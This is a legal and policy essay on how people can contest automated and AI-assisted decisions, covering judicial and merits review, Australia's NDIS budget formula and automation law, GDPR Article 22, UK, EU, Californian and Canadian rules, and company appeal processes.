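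The duty to make inquiries comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education minister ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the new council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether the council could do this without their help, so he had not taken reasonable steps to inform himself.

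Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI system should also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. He thinks the present test could accommodate this, because information about reliability may be essential to a rational decision. But the test is hard for claimants to meet. In a case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court said that a claimant does not prove a breach by showing that further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. The claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who writes a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this test is strict enough on officials who use AI.

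British asylum decisions may eventually test the point. According to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, the Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and the other to search policy information. The campaign group found that the department's experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the department does not tell claimants about the tools. Whether this breaches the duty would depend partly on how often the officials deciding claims consult the original records, and on what testing the department did before relying on the summaries.

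### What courts have done so far

An early test of process review came from Canada, where Majid Haghshenas, a 33-year-old Iranian citizen, applied for a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. An officer in Ankara refused the application because the officer thought the business plan's profit forecast was speculative and was not satisfied that Haghshenas would leave Canada at the end of his stay. Haghshenas objected that Chinook, a government tool for displaying and processing applications, had used AI to help reach the decision.

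The Federal Court of Canada (2023) dismissed his case. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found on the evidence that an officer had made the decision. He therefore held that the use of AI was irrelevant and that the only issue was whether the decision was fair and reasonable. To hold otherwise, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance". He also refused to reweigh the evidence.

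The judgment is a weak guide to cases where AI has a larger role in the decision. CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, notes that nobody briefed the court on how Chinook works. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports the department's position that the tool neither uses AI for decisions nor recommends them. If that is right, the court ruled on AI in a case that involved little or none. Its reasoning also relied on an officer having made the decision, whereas the benefits agent acted alone. Later claimants may struggle to learn enough to show that their case is different. In *Mehrara* (2024), another Canadian case about Chinook, the court considered how much an applicant is entitled to know about such tools. The Administrative Law Matters blog post *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*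 sums up the answer as "not much at all".

A 2025 South African ruling reached the opposite result in a different kind of challenge. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that the High Court found the automated system for vetting applicants for a poverty grant unconstitutional and invalid. A think tank and a campaign group brought the case. Because they challenged the vetting system itself, rather than a single refusal as Mr Haghshenas did, the judges could not treat the automation as irrelevant. The government has appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal will hear the case.

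### Can judicial review cope?

Sales was cautiously optimistic in 2025. He said that judges have dealt with statistics and technical evidence before and that existing principles can develop case by case, but he also listed many difficulties. A claimant may need to see code that a supplier regards as a trade secret. She may need an expert to explain it, and the court may have to hear experts from both sides cross-examined, which is slow, expensive and unusual in judicial review. In England she must bring her claim promptly and within three months at the latest, which leaves very little time to investigate an opaque system.

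Sales proposed that judges extend the deadline where necessary, require candour before the claim begins, and make the agency explain its system when there are signs of a wider fault. Because software often cannot explain a decision on the spot, judges could also be more willing to accept an explanation the agency produces later, although they should examine it carefully. In the 2024 lecture, he went further, saying that where an agency cannot explain how its system works, courts might have to presume the decision unlawful and order a human official to retake it. The 2025 lecture does not repeat this suggestion.

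A presumption like that would help the recipient, because she could win without proving how the agent went wrong. It would also give agencies a strong reason to avoid systems they cannot explain. But a court might quash many correct decisions, and a human official working from the same bad data could repeat the mistake. Shifting the burden of explanation to the agency seems more measured, because the agency has the logs and the contract with the supplier and can look for the fault far more easily than she can.

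### Which step is the decision?

The benefits agent took seven steps, and the recipient cannot challenge each one separately. Under Australia's main judicial review statute, a reviewable decision must generally be final or settle an issue in practice, so a conclusion reached "as a step along the way" ordinarily does not qualify. The trial judge in *Pintarich* set out this rule, which comes from earlier High Court judgments.

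- The income finding of 1,800 is ordinarily a step along the way. It might become a decision if it had its own legal effect, for example if the housing authority had to set her rent from the same figure.
- The cut to 50 dollars is a reviewable decision, because it fixes what the agency will pay her.
- The debt of 2,700 is a second one. If she really had earned 1,800 in the latest fortnight but only 900 before that, the cut would be right and the debt wrong.
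- The referral to the recovery agent probably just carries out the debt decision. But if the law lets the agency choose between collecting now, waiting and accepting instalments, the choice to collect now may be a decision too.

She can still use the income finding in her case by challenging the cut and the debt and arguing that the misread payslip makes both unlawful. If the court quashes the debt, the referral loses its basis. The recovery agent's later acts need separate attention, since an order to take money out of her wages could be a new decision with its own time limit.

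### A faultless procedure and a wrong record

Suppose a careful official, not an agent, handles the version of the benefits case in which the employer's records wrongly show 1,800 dollars. The recipient tells the official that she earned 900 dollars but has no documents because her employer pays her in cash. The official calls the employer, and a clerk reads out the same wrong entry. The official then cuts her payment to 50 dollars and explains why in a clear letter.

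None of the grounds obviously helps her. The official had the legal power, heard her side, considered only income, and had evidence from the employer. The formula left no discretion, the result followed from the evidence, and the letter gave reasons. Her complaint is that the official believed the wrong source, which a judge will usually treat as a request to reweigh the evidence. Mr Haghshenas had the same problem. The judgment mentions two figures for his company's first-year profit, 549,000 and 220,000 dollars. The judge did not need to decide which was right because he considered both speculative.

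If the employer later finds its mistake and writes to confirm 900, she may succeed in England. English courts can correct a mistake about an established fact if the evidence is uncontentious, the mistake was not her fault and it played a material part in the decision. Australian courts are more reluctant to do this. In either country, she would do better to send the letter to the agency or to a merits reviewer.

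AI agents make this kind of case more likely, because one system's output often becomes another's record. One agent might extract wages from scanned documents, while a second applies the formula, asks the recipient for comments and writes the reasons. If the first agent wrongly enters 1,800, the second can follow every rule and still reach the wrong result, and its log will contain no sign of the error. The recipient's best argument is then the *Tameside* duty, since she can ask what the agency did to find out whether the first agent was reliable. If the agency did nothing, she has a reasonable case. If it had tested the agent on thousands of payslips and found very few mistakes, a judge could well decide that relying on it was reasonable, and leave her payment at 50 dollars.

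## When a binding formula limits the reviewer: Australian disability budgets

The recipient in the benefits case disputes only the income that went into the formula. People who object to the formula itself have a much weaker case, even on merits review. Australia's disability scheme is about to put many people in that position.

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as help at home, therapy and wheelchairs for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing for members of parliament, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Each participant gets a plan with a budget from the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme and pays out more than 50 billion dollars a year.

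### Disputes under the current method

NDIA staff currently decide which supports are reasonable and necessary for a participant and what each should cost. Software can draft a typical package, but staff can change the draft. A participant who thinks the budget is too small can ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. If the agency has funded 14 hours of help a week and an occupational therapist persuades the tribunal that the participant needs 20, the tribunal can put 20 in the plan.

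Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported in the Guardian that the tribunal received 7,132 new cases about the scheme in the year to June 2025, 76% more than the year before. The agency's decision changed in 73% of them. In May 2026, National Legal Aid's *More support for people appealing decisions about the National Disability Insurance Scheme* (2026) put appeals at more than double their 2023–24 level, which would be over 8,000 a year if the two counts are comparable. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Caseload 2026-27* (2026), published in August, shows that the tribunal changed only about a third of decisions across all its work.

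The tribunal counts a decision as "changed" even when it sends the case back to the agency or the two sides settle, so a change does not always mean that a tribunal member disagreed with the agency. An agency may settle a weak claim to save the cost of a hearing, but it is unlikely to do so in most of its cases. The 73% therefore still suggests that many of the original budgets were hard to defend.

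### From assessment to budget

In 2024, Parliament changed the law to introduce a different method, called new framework planning. The government delayed its start from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027 after hearing from people with disabilities and their families, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules public consultation on new framework planning*. Adults will move first, and the government expects to have moved everyone by December 2030. The NDIA's *Quarterly Report Q1 2026–27* (2026), which covers the three months to September, shows that the agency was still aiming for April and had completed more than 3,000 simulated assessments. The tribunal figures above therefore all concern the old method.

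The new method begins with a support needs assessment. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, a trained assessor has a guided conversation with the participant about 12 areas of life, such as mobility, self-care and communication. The assessor records how much support the person needs and how often, using a modified version of a tool called I-CAN. A questionnaire covers living arrangements and help from family. Some participants also have one or more of 23 targeted assessments, for needs such as epilepsy or home modifications.

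The budget method then uses the assessment report to calculate funding. It sorts support into 18 categories, each with its own way of calculating the amount. The agency might use a market price for a manual wheelchair, a fixed funding level for behaviour support, and an estimate of hours for help with daily activities. It adjusts some amounts, such as those for people in remote places. An NDIA official, called the delegate, then reviews the budget and approves the plan.

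The method will be part of the NDIS rules, which the minister makes under the Act and which have the force of law. A tribunal will therefore have to apply it, even where it would have had good reason to depart from a policy. The rules may also adopt documents that the NDIA writes and updates itself, such as price lists. A tribunal could ordinarily treat an agency's price list as guidance, but once the rules adopt the list, the tribunal has to use the agency's prices.

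Under section 32K, as amended by the 2026 Act, the minister's rules may set the amount for a support at more than, equal to or less than its actual cost, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The rules may also set a maximum for a type of support, which a calculation can never exceed.

### What the tribunal can correct

The department has not yet published the calculations, so the numbers in this example are invented. A man needs 20 hours of help at home each week. The rules multiply those hours by 70 dollars and by 52 weeks, which gives 72,800 dollars a year. He asks the tribunal for more money in each of four situations.

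| What the man objects to | His yearly budget | What the tribunal can do |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor recorded 14 hours instead of 20 | 50,960 | Arrange a replacement assessment. If it records 20 hours, the budget becomes 72,800 |
| The calculation used 48 weeks instead of 52 | 67,200 | Correct the sum to 72,800 |
| He needs much of his help at weekends, so an hour costs him 80 dollars on average | 72,800, which buys 17.5 hours a week | Affirm the budget, because the rules allow 70 dollars an hour |
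| The rules cap help at home at 60,000 | 60,000, which buys about 16 hours a week at 70 dollars | Affirm the budget, because nothing may exceed the cap |

A reviewer bound by a formula can check only the inputs and the arithmetic, even when the mistake is in the formula itself. In the weekend and cap examples, everybody may agree that the man needs 20 hours and that the budget will not cover them, but the budget still stands. The rules allow only one correct answer, so the reviewer does not consider which answer would be preferable.

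He also has less control over the inputs than the woman in the benefits case. Her tribunal could settle her income from pay records, but a tribunal that disbelieves a needs assessment apparently cannot write 20 hours into the report itself. It has to arrange a replacement, and under section 32L the assessor must be a member of the agency's staff, a consultant the agency engages, or someone named in the rules. The rules will also list the information an assessor must consider and the information an assessor must ignore. The occupational therapist's report may persuade the tribunal that the first assessment was wrong but have no direct effect on the second.

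### What the government and its critics get right

In January 2026, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing set out the government's view of the new reviews in *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026). The tribunal keeps its legal role of deciding in the delegate's place, with the same rules and powers. It can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the method properly. It can arrange a full or partial replacement assessment, which may raise the assessed needs, lower them or leave them unchanged. It can also review other parts of the plan, such as how long each funding period lasts and who manages the money.

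Lyons reported that at a staff briefing in November 2025, an NDIA director explained that the delegate can accept the assessment behind a budget or ask for another one, but cannot alter the budget. Desmond Lee, a regional general manager, passed on legal advice that the tribunal could order the agency to assess someone again but could not have an outside party do it. Lyons (2025) then reported in *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts* that executives had confirmed to a Senate committee that, in most cases, participants would no longer be able to appeal the total to any external body.

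The government is right about the law. A merits reviewer has never had more power than the person who made the decision, and delegates are losing their discretion over the amount. The tribunal still has the same powers as the delegate, but Parliament has greatly reduced those powers. The critics go slightly too far if they mean that no review can change the total, since the man whose assessor recorded 14 hours could gain almost 22,000 dollars on review.

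But the critics are right that participants lose the chance to have a tribunal decide whether their funding is enough and act on the answer. Under the new method, nobody handling an individual case has that job. A participant could therefore lose at the tribunal even after proving that his budget falls short of his needs, despite the department's assurance that review rights continue.

It is less clear who sets the new budget after a successful challenge. According to Lee, the tribunal sends the plan back, and the agency reassesses the person and sets a new budget. That would make merits review in these cases much like process review. Under the Parliament of Australia's memorandum, however, the tribunal itself would use the chief executive's powers to arrange the new assessment. It could then presumably apply the method to the new report and substitute the resulting budget. This seems the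 better reading because it fits the tribunal's ordinary powers, but the rules are unfinished and no case has tested it.

### Is a binding formula a bad idea?

The government has a reasonable argument for the formula. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing attributes inconsistent budgets and the growing number of disputes to the lack of a standard way to record people's needs. If two people with the same needs get different budgets, and the one who can find a lawyer and pay for expert reports then wins a larger one, individual review has made the scheme less equal. A formula would treat them alike without an appeal. The government also wants to limit the scheme's cost growth to 5 or 6 per cent a year, and Parliament is entitled to decide how much to spend.

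A formula can be fair to most people and still fail those with unusual needs, for whom an individual decision matters most. Fewer successful appeals would not prove that budgets had improved. If reviewers can no longer ask whether a budget is adequate, the share of changed decisions will probably fall even if the budgets get worse. That share could also be misleadingly high, because the tribunal counts a case as changed when it sends it back for a new assessment, even if the new assessment produces the same budget.

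Somebody who objects to the formula therefore has to challenge the rules, either politically or in court. A court can examine whether the minister had the power to make a rule, and the Act requires the minister to consider its objects and principles as well as the scheme's finances. Process review can therefore be used to challenge a formula that binds the merits reviewer. But it is now very difficult to argue that a reasonable and necessary budget must at least cover the cost of the support, because the Act expressly allows amounts below cost.

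People can challenge the formula politically only if they see it in time. In *RVA Submission NDIS New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), Rare Voices Australia complained that meaningful consultation was impossible because the government had not supplied the budget methodology, the rules for weighing evidence or practical protections for review. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing promised draft rules and more detail on the calculations later in 2026, after further testing. Georgia van Toorn, an expert on the scheme quoted by the Parliamentary Library, argues that if algorithms decide who gets support, their modelling and classification rules must also be open to scrutiny. The case for publishing the method is stronger here than for an ordinary policy, because a tribunal cannot correct it in individual cases.

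### What the 2026 Act lets computers decide

The Act that allows budgets below cost also gives the agency power to automate decisions. Parliament passed it on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026). The automation provisions took effect a week later. The Human Technology Institute (2026) at the University of Technology Sydney told a Senate inquiry that these provisions cover a broad range of actions, including many types of decision.

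Section 59B lets the agency's chief executive arrange in writing for computer programs to act under listed parts of the Act. The law then treats a program's actions as the chief executive's own, which avoids the doubt in *Pintarich* about whether there was a decision. A participant can ask for merits review or go to court just as if a person had decided. The section preserves existing rights but adds none, so actions that were not open to merits review before still are not.

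The chief executive may also replace a program's decision if they find that it is not "correct or preferable", the same standard that the tribunal uses. The new decision can take effect from the date of the old one. This could help people who never apply for review, for instance if the agency finds that a program has misread hundreds of invoices. Individuals cannot require the chief executive to use this power, though, and the government suggests that people who notice such mistakes complain to the agency. The chief executive cannot delegate powers relating to automation. If that rule also covers replacing decisions, as the Parliament of Australia's memorandum implies, one person would have to correct the mistakes of a system that handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day.

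Under section 59D, a program may exercise a discretion or make an evaluative judgement only by following a published decision tree, which the Act calls a standard operating procedure instrument. The tree lists circumstances that a computer can establish objectively and the result that must always follow from each. Any case outside the list goes to a person. In the government's example, a program could approve a routine claim for assistive technology if the item is under a cost threshold, is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. The chief executive must put a proposed tree on the agency's website seven days before making it, and the final version goes on the public register of legislation.

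A decision tree of this kind would not have helped the recipient in the benefits case, because whether her income is above 300 dollars is an objective question and the agent got her income wrong. But the tree should limit a reviewer much less than the budget method does. It controls what the program does, and the memorandum describes it as administrative, so a tribunal is probably free to reach a different result on the same facts.

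Sections 32L and 32K, on the new needs assessments and budgets, are not on the first list of provisions the agency may automate. That list, in section 59C, covers the grouping of supports in old-style plans, payment claims and maximum prices. According to the memorandum, too much work remained on the planning process to decide whether and how to automate it. The minister can add sections later through an instrument that Parliament can disallow. If a decision involves judgement, the minister must first be satisfied that automating it is appropriate.

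Leaving budgets off the list may not change much for participants. A program that only helps an official decide generally needs no authority under these provisions, and the government expects computers to at least assist with the new budgets. An agency spokesperson told the Guardian that the new method "is not an automated system" because trained assessors will do the assessments. But if software calculates the amount and the delegate cannot alter it, the delegate's approval protects the participant only against a bad assessment or a faulty calculation. The safeguards for automated judgement, such as the published tree, might not apply.

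The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a computer program does only what the chief executive could lawfully do, and notices that the law already requires must tell people when a program made the decision. Breaking either duty does not make the decision invalid, so a participant who challenges it in court will need some other ground. The government defends this as necessary for certainty when a program makes thousands of decisions a day, and points out that judicial review remains available.

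Parliament has ordered an independent review of the changes, including their effect on review and appeal rights. It is due to begin in October 2027, about six months after the first adults start moving to the new budgets. The median case at the Administrative Review Tribunal recently took 63 weeks, so the reviewers may have very few finished disputes about the formula to examine.

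## What current laws and companies offer people who contest automated decisions

An Australian who disputes a disability budget can go to a tribunal, but someone whose payout was cut by a private insurer's AI agent usually can't do that or seek judicial review. Data protection and technology laws may help them more, because several give people rights against whoever used the automated system, including a company. Under most of these rights, the person has to go back to the organisation that made the decision, and the laws often leave open what it has to reconsider.

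### Article 22 in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions, such as refusing a benefit or a loan, that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to "obtain human intervention", to put forward a point of view and to "contest the decision".

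The insurer would probably rely on its contract. The woman could then send in her bank statements and insist that someone at the insurer look at them. This is closer to merits review than to process review, because she disputes the result and can offer new evidence. But Article 22 has no equivalent of the "correct or preferable" standard for deciding when to replace a decision, and the reviewer may work alongside the people who run the agent.

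A benefits agency would more often rely on a law that authorises automation. That law must include "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 does not specify them, so one country might provide a full appeal and another something much weaker.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a person took a real part in the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites guidelines in which EU regulators required the human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". An official who approves "income 1,800, new rate 50" without opening the payslip would probably not meet that standard. The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in 2023, when it held that a company's credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. An agent that only passes a finding to another organisation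 may therefore fall under Article 22 too.

Uber drivers have tested the rule. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company 824,990,000 euros because its software had suspended or closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, told reporters that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

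The authority ruled on how Uber made its decisions and what it told drivers, which resembles process review on a large scale. A fine does not establish whether a particular driver committed fraud, and it does not pay him for the weeks he could not work.

Article 22 could still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could also have called automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The change was missing from an early draft of the member states' compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 but still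 had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). As of December 2026, Article 22 remains in force unamended.

### The British replacement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards, and notes that the new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

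A British insurer can now let a computer make significant decisions alone in most cases. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, so the insurer would need the woman's explicit consent or a strong public-interest justification for an agent to use her medical records. When a computer makes a significant decision alone, the insurer must tell her about it, let her make representations and contest it, and provide "human intervention on the part of the controller". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use her data, so the Act provides for review inside the insurer.

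The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has supplied many of the missing details in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). Under the guidance, the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, see all the relevant data the system used and consider any new evidence. The organisation should keep a record of the review and has one month to respond, or up to three if the case is complex. Random spot checks do not count, because the person affected must be able to ask for the review.

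A reviewer who followed this guidance would in effect be doing a merits review, but not an independent one. If the insurer's reviewer read the file and the bank statements and had the power to restore the payout, the woman might never need a tribunal.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not yet final. Regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising, still described its guidance in this area as forthcoming on 13 November. The ICO also asked for evidence about AI agents until 20 November, including on who counts as the controller, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). If one company supplies an agent and another uses it, the person affected needs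 to know which of them must provide a human reviewer.

Some employers seem unprepared for these duties. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* summarises the ICO's discussions with more than 30 employers, which often used automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight. The four safeguards apply whenever nobody meaningfully checks a rejection, even if the employer does not realise that its process is automated.

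The Act lets the police withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable. Because nobody has to ask for this review, it covers people who do not know that a computer made a decision about them, but they have no chance to correct the facts.

### Explanations under the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of many "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Someone can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies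 when a human made the final decision with the system's help.

Article 86 gives the recipient in the benefits case no reviewer, so it provides neither merits review nor process review, but it can help her prepare for either. If an explanation showed that the agency had recorded an income of 1,800 dollars, she would know to look for her payslips, and a lawyer would have grounds to ask what evidence supported that figure.

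The Act originally set Article 86 to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone many of the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 in these fields. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the deal sets fixed dates for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to have kept its original date. It may not be much use yet, because people will rarely ask for an explanation of a system they have not heard about, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk also start later.

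### Online platforms and outside dispute bodies

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms since February 2024. It gives users a more detailed way to contest decisions than any other law discussed here, but it covers only decisions about content, accounts and payments on those platforms. Small companies are generally exempt.

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must let users complain for free for at least six months after it removes a post or suspends an account. If the complaint shows that the post was neither illegal nor against the platform's terms, or that the user's conduct did not justify the penalty, the platform must reverse its decision. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". This is merits review by the original decision-maker, which may use software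 to help.

Article 21 lets the user go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays the fees if the body finds for the user, and a user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform's costs unless she acted in bad faith. The body can consider whether the post was hate speech, as a merits reviewer would, but it cannot impose a binding settlement. A platform that disagrees can leave the account closed, and the user would then have to go to court.

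### California and Canada

California's rules cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit or healthcare. These businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decisions, unless they offer an appeal to a human reviewer with "authority to overturn the decision". The reviewer must understand the system's output and consider it along with other relevant information, including anything the person sends in.

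This is merits review, and the rules are more exact than Article 22 about what a reviewer does. People cannot use them until 1 January 2027, when the duties start. The rules do not cover government agencies, and insurance is not among the listed decisions, so they would not help a Californian in the insured woman's position. They also exempt some decisions about hiring and allocating work.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is a policy covering systems that federal departments have developed or bought since April 2020. Departments must tell people about the "recourse options" for challenging a decision, but they do not have to create new ones, so the kind of review available depends on the programme. A person whose work permit application fails, like Mr Haghshenas, may have little recourse beyond judicial review. The directive offers more protection before a decision is made.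 Departments rate each system on a four-level scale of impact, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

### How the rights compare

The table describes the legal texts, but an organisation can offer more than they require. The ICO's draft guidance would fill some of the gaps in the British row.

| Right | Closest model | Can the reviewer change the outcome? | Must the reviewer be human? | Is the reviewer independent? | Must the reviewer receive the record? |
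|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Merits review, with no stated standard | Implied | Yes | No | Not stated |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Merits review, with no stated standard | Implied; the draft guidance expects it | Yes | No | Not in the Act; the draft guidance expects it |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Neither; an explanation only | No reviewer | No reviewer | No reviewer | No reviewer |
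| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Merits review by the platform | Yes | Staff must supervise | No | Not stated |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | Merits review without substitution | No, the result is not binding | Not stated | Yes | Not stated, but the platform must cooperate in good faith |
| California, from January 2027 | Merits review by the business | Yes | Yes | No | Must consider the output and other relevant information |
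| Canada's directive | Whatever the programme already has | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme |

None of these rights gives people an independent reviewer who can replace the decision, as Australia's tribunal can. The closest is review by an Article 21 dispute body, which can disagree with a platform but not overrule it. Someone who loses can still complain to a regulator or sue, but a regulator may punish the organisation without changing the decision.

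### Australia's proposals

Australia has strong merits review but no general law on automated decisions. In July 2023, the royal commission into Robodebt recommended one. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). On 20 July 2026, ministers promised a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies as one of several AI safety priorities. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* puts the Attorney-General in charge but does not mention review rights. In The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, spoke of transparency and a clear code of practice. Such a code may not give affected people any rights they can enforce.

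Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September. Her summary, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), describes it as a single standard for the whole federal government. Agencies would have to be open about where they use automation, officials would supervise high-risk decisions and could overrule the computer, and the people affected would have "a fast, genuine right to review". Private member's bills like this one seldom pass in Australia without government support.

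Chaney's main example is aged care. For most of a year, an automated tool determined how much support older people received at home, and officials could not override results they believed were wrong. The Ombudsman opened an investigation, and pressure from the Senate led to a fix. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports Chaney's complaint that the fix covered only results that are "clearly incorrect". That test is narrower than "correct or preferable". An official who thinks 12 hours of help would suit a frail man better than 10 could not change the result unless 10 was clearly incorrect.

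The override in Chaney's bill would go some way towards merits review, since a person could change the result. How much it would help the recipient in the benefits case depends on what "genuine" review means. A fresh decision by someone with authority over the result would help her, but a check that the software had applied its rules would leave her at 50 dollars. She already has a right to go to the tribunal, but a case there often takes more than a year, so the larger gain for her would be speed.

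Drafters will also have to decide whether a decision that replaces a computer's is itself subject to merits review, a question the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) raises in its guidance for departments. If it were not, an agency could take away a person's tribunal rights by correcting the computer's decision badly.

A separate change to privacy law starts on 10 December 2026. Organisations will have to describe in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their computer programs make and what personal information those programs use, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). This may help someone find out that software was involved, but it gives them no way to contest the result.

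### How company appeals work

Many companies offer appeals that no law requires. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI let users appeal account suspensions. Similarly, a social media platform might close the account a photographer uses to sell prints because an AI system mistook one of her beach pictures for pornography. She could then fill in a form explaining what the picture shows. An employee, a contractor or another AI system would compare the picture with the platform's rules, and the platform would either restore the account or send her a short refusal.

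This is a limited form of merits review. The reviewer can look at the picture again and reverse the result, but decides only whether she broke the company's rules as the company interprets them. If the rules ban all nudity, a reviewer who finds the picture harmless may still have to uphold the closure, much as an Australian tribunal must accept a binding formula. Terms of service also often let a company close accounts at its own discretion, which makes it hard to say what would count as a wrong decision.

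A user who loses her account over a picture may not know which picture it was. If she has to explain on the appeal form why the platform should restore her account, and the form doesn't identify the picture, she may defend the wrong one. In the EU, she could contest the decision under the Digital Services Act, including through an outside dispute body. Elsewhere, the company's decision is usually final unless she can afford to sue.

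Meta went further by creating the Oversight Board, to which Facebook and Instagram users can appeal after Meta has reviewed its own decision. The Board chooses which cases to hear and publishes its reasoning. Meta has committed to carry out the Board's decisions on disputed content unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the Board's policy recommendations. The Board is therefore a kind of merits reviewer that can substitute its own decision for Meta's in the few cases it selects.

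Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify a private company's power to make the rules. He calls for "a credible second look", meaning accessible challenges, impartial review and remedies that correct the rules as well as individual results. By this standard, the photographer's appeal fails on impartiality even if she wins. If the company restores her account but keeps using the faulty detector, it will wrongly close other people's accounts.

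### Should everyone have a right to contest?

American law has no general right of this kind. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that it should have one. They start from due process, the constitutional principle that government must normally give people notice and a hearing before taking something important from them, and adapt it to AI decisions. Urban also chaired the board of California's privacy regulator when it adopted the appeal rule.

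Proposals for regulating AI in the United States had mostly focused on checking systems before and during use. Kaminski and Urban want an individual right as well, partly because the person affected often has information that the system lacks. An audit of the benefits agent, for example, would not reveal what one recipient earned in March. They also value the hearing for its own sake, because they think people harmed by a decision deserve a chance to respond to it.

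"The Right to Contest AI" sorts contest rights by whether the law sets precise rules or a general standard, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive entitlement. This helps explain why Article 22 of the GDPR can disappoint people who rely on it. For example, it gives a woman whose insurance claim is refused by an automated system a general right to contest the decision, but her entitlement to the money has to come from her contract. If the contract lets the insurer pay whatever it considers reasonable, a human reviewer can listen to her and still refuse without making an obvious mistake.

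The usual objection to individual rights is that they favor people with time, confidence and good records. Someone who has just lost most of her income may not be able to write an appeal. This is a reason to check systems as well, as Kaminski and Urban propose, and to keep appeals simple, but it does not justify refusing a hearing to people who ask for one.

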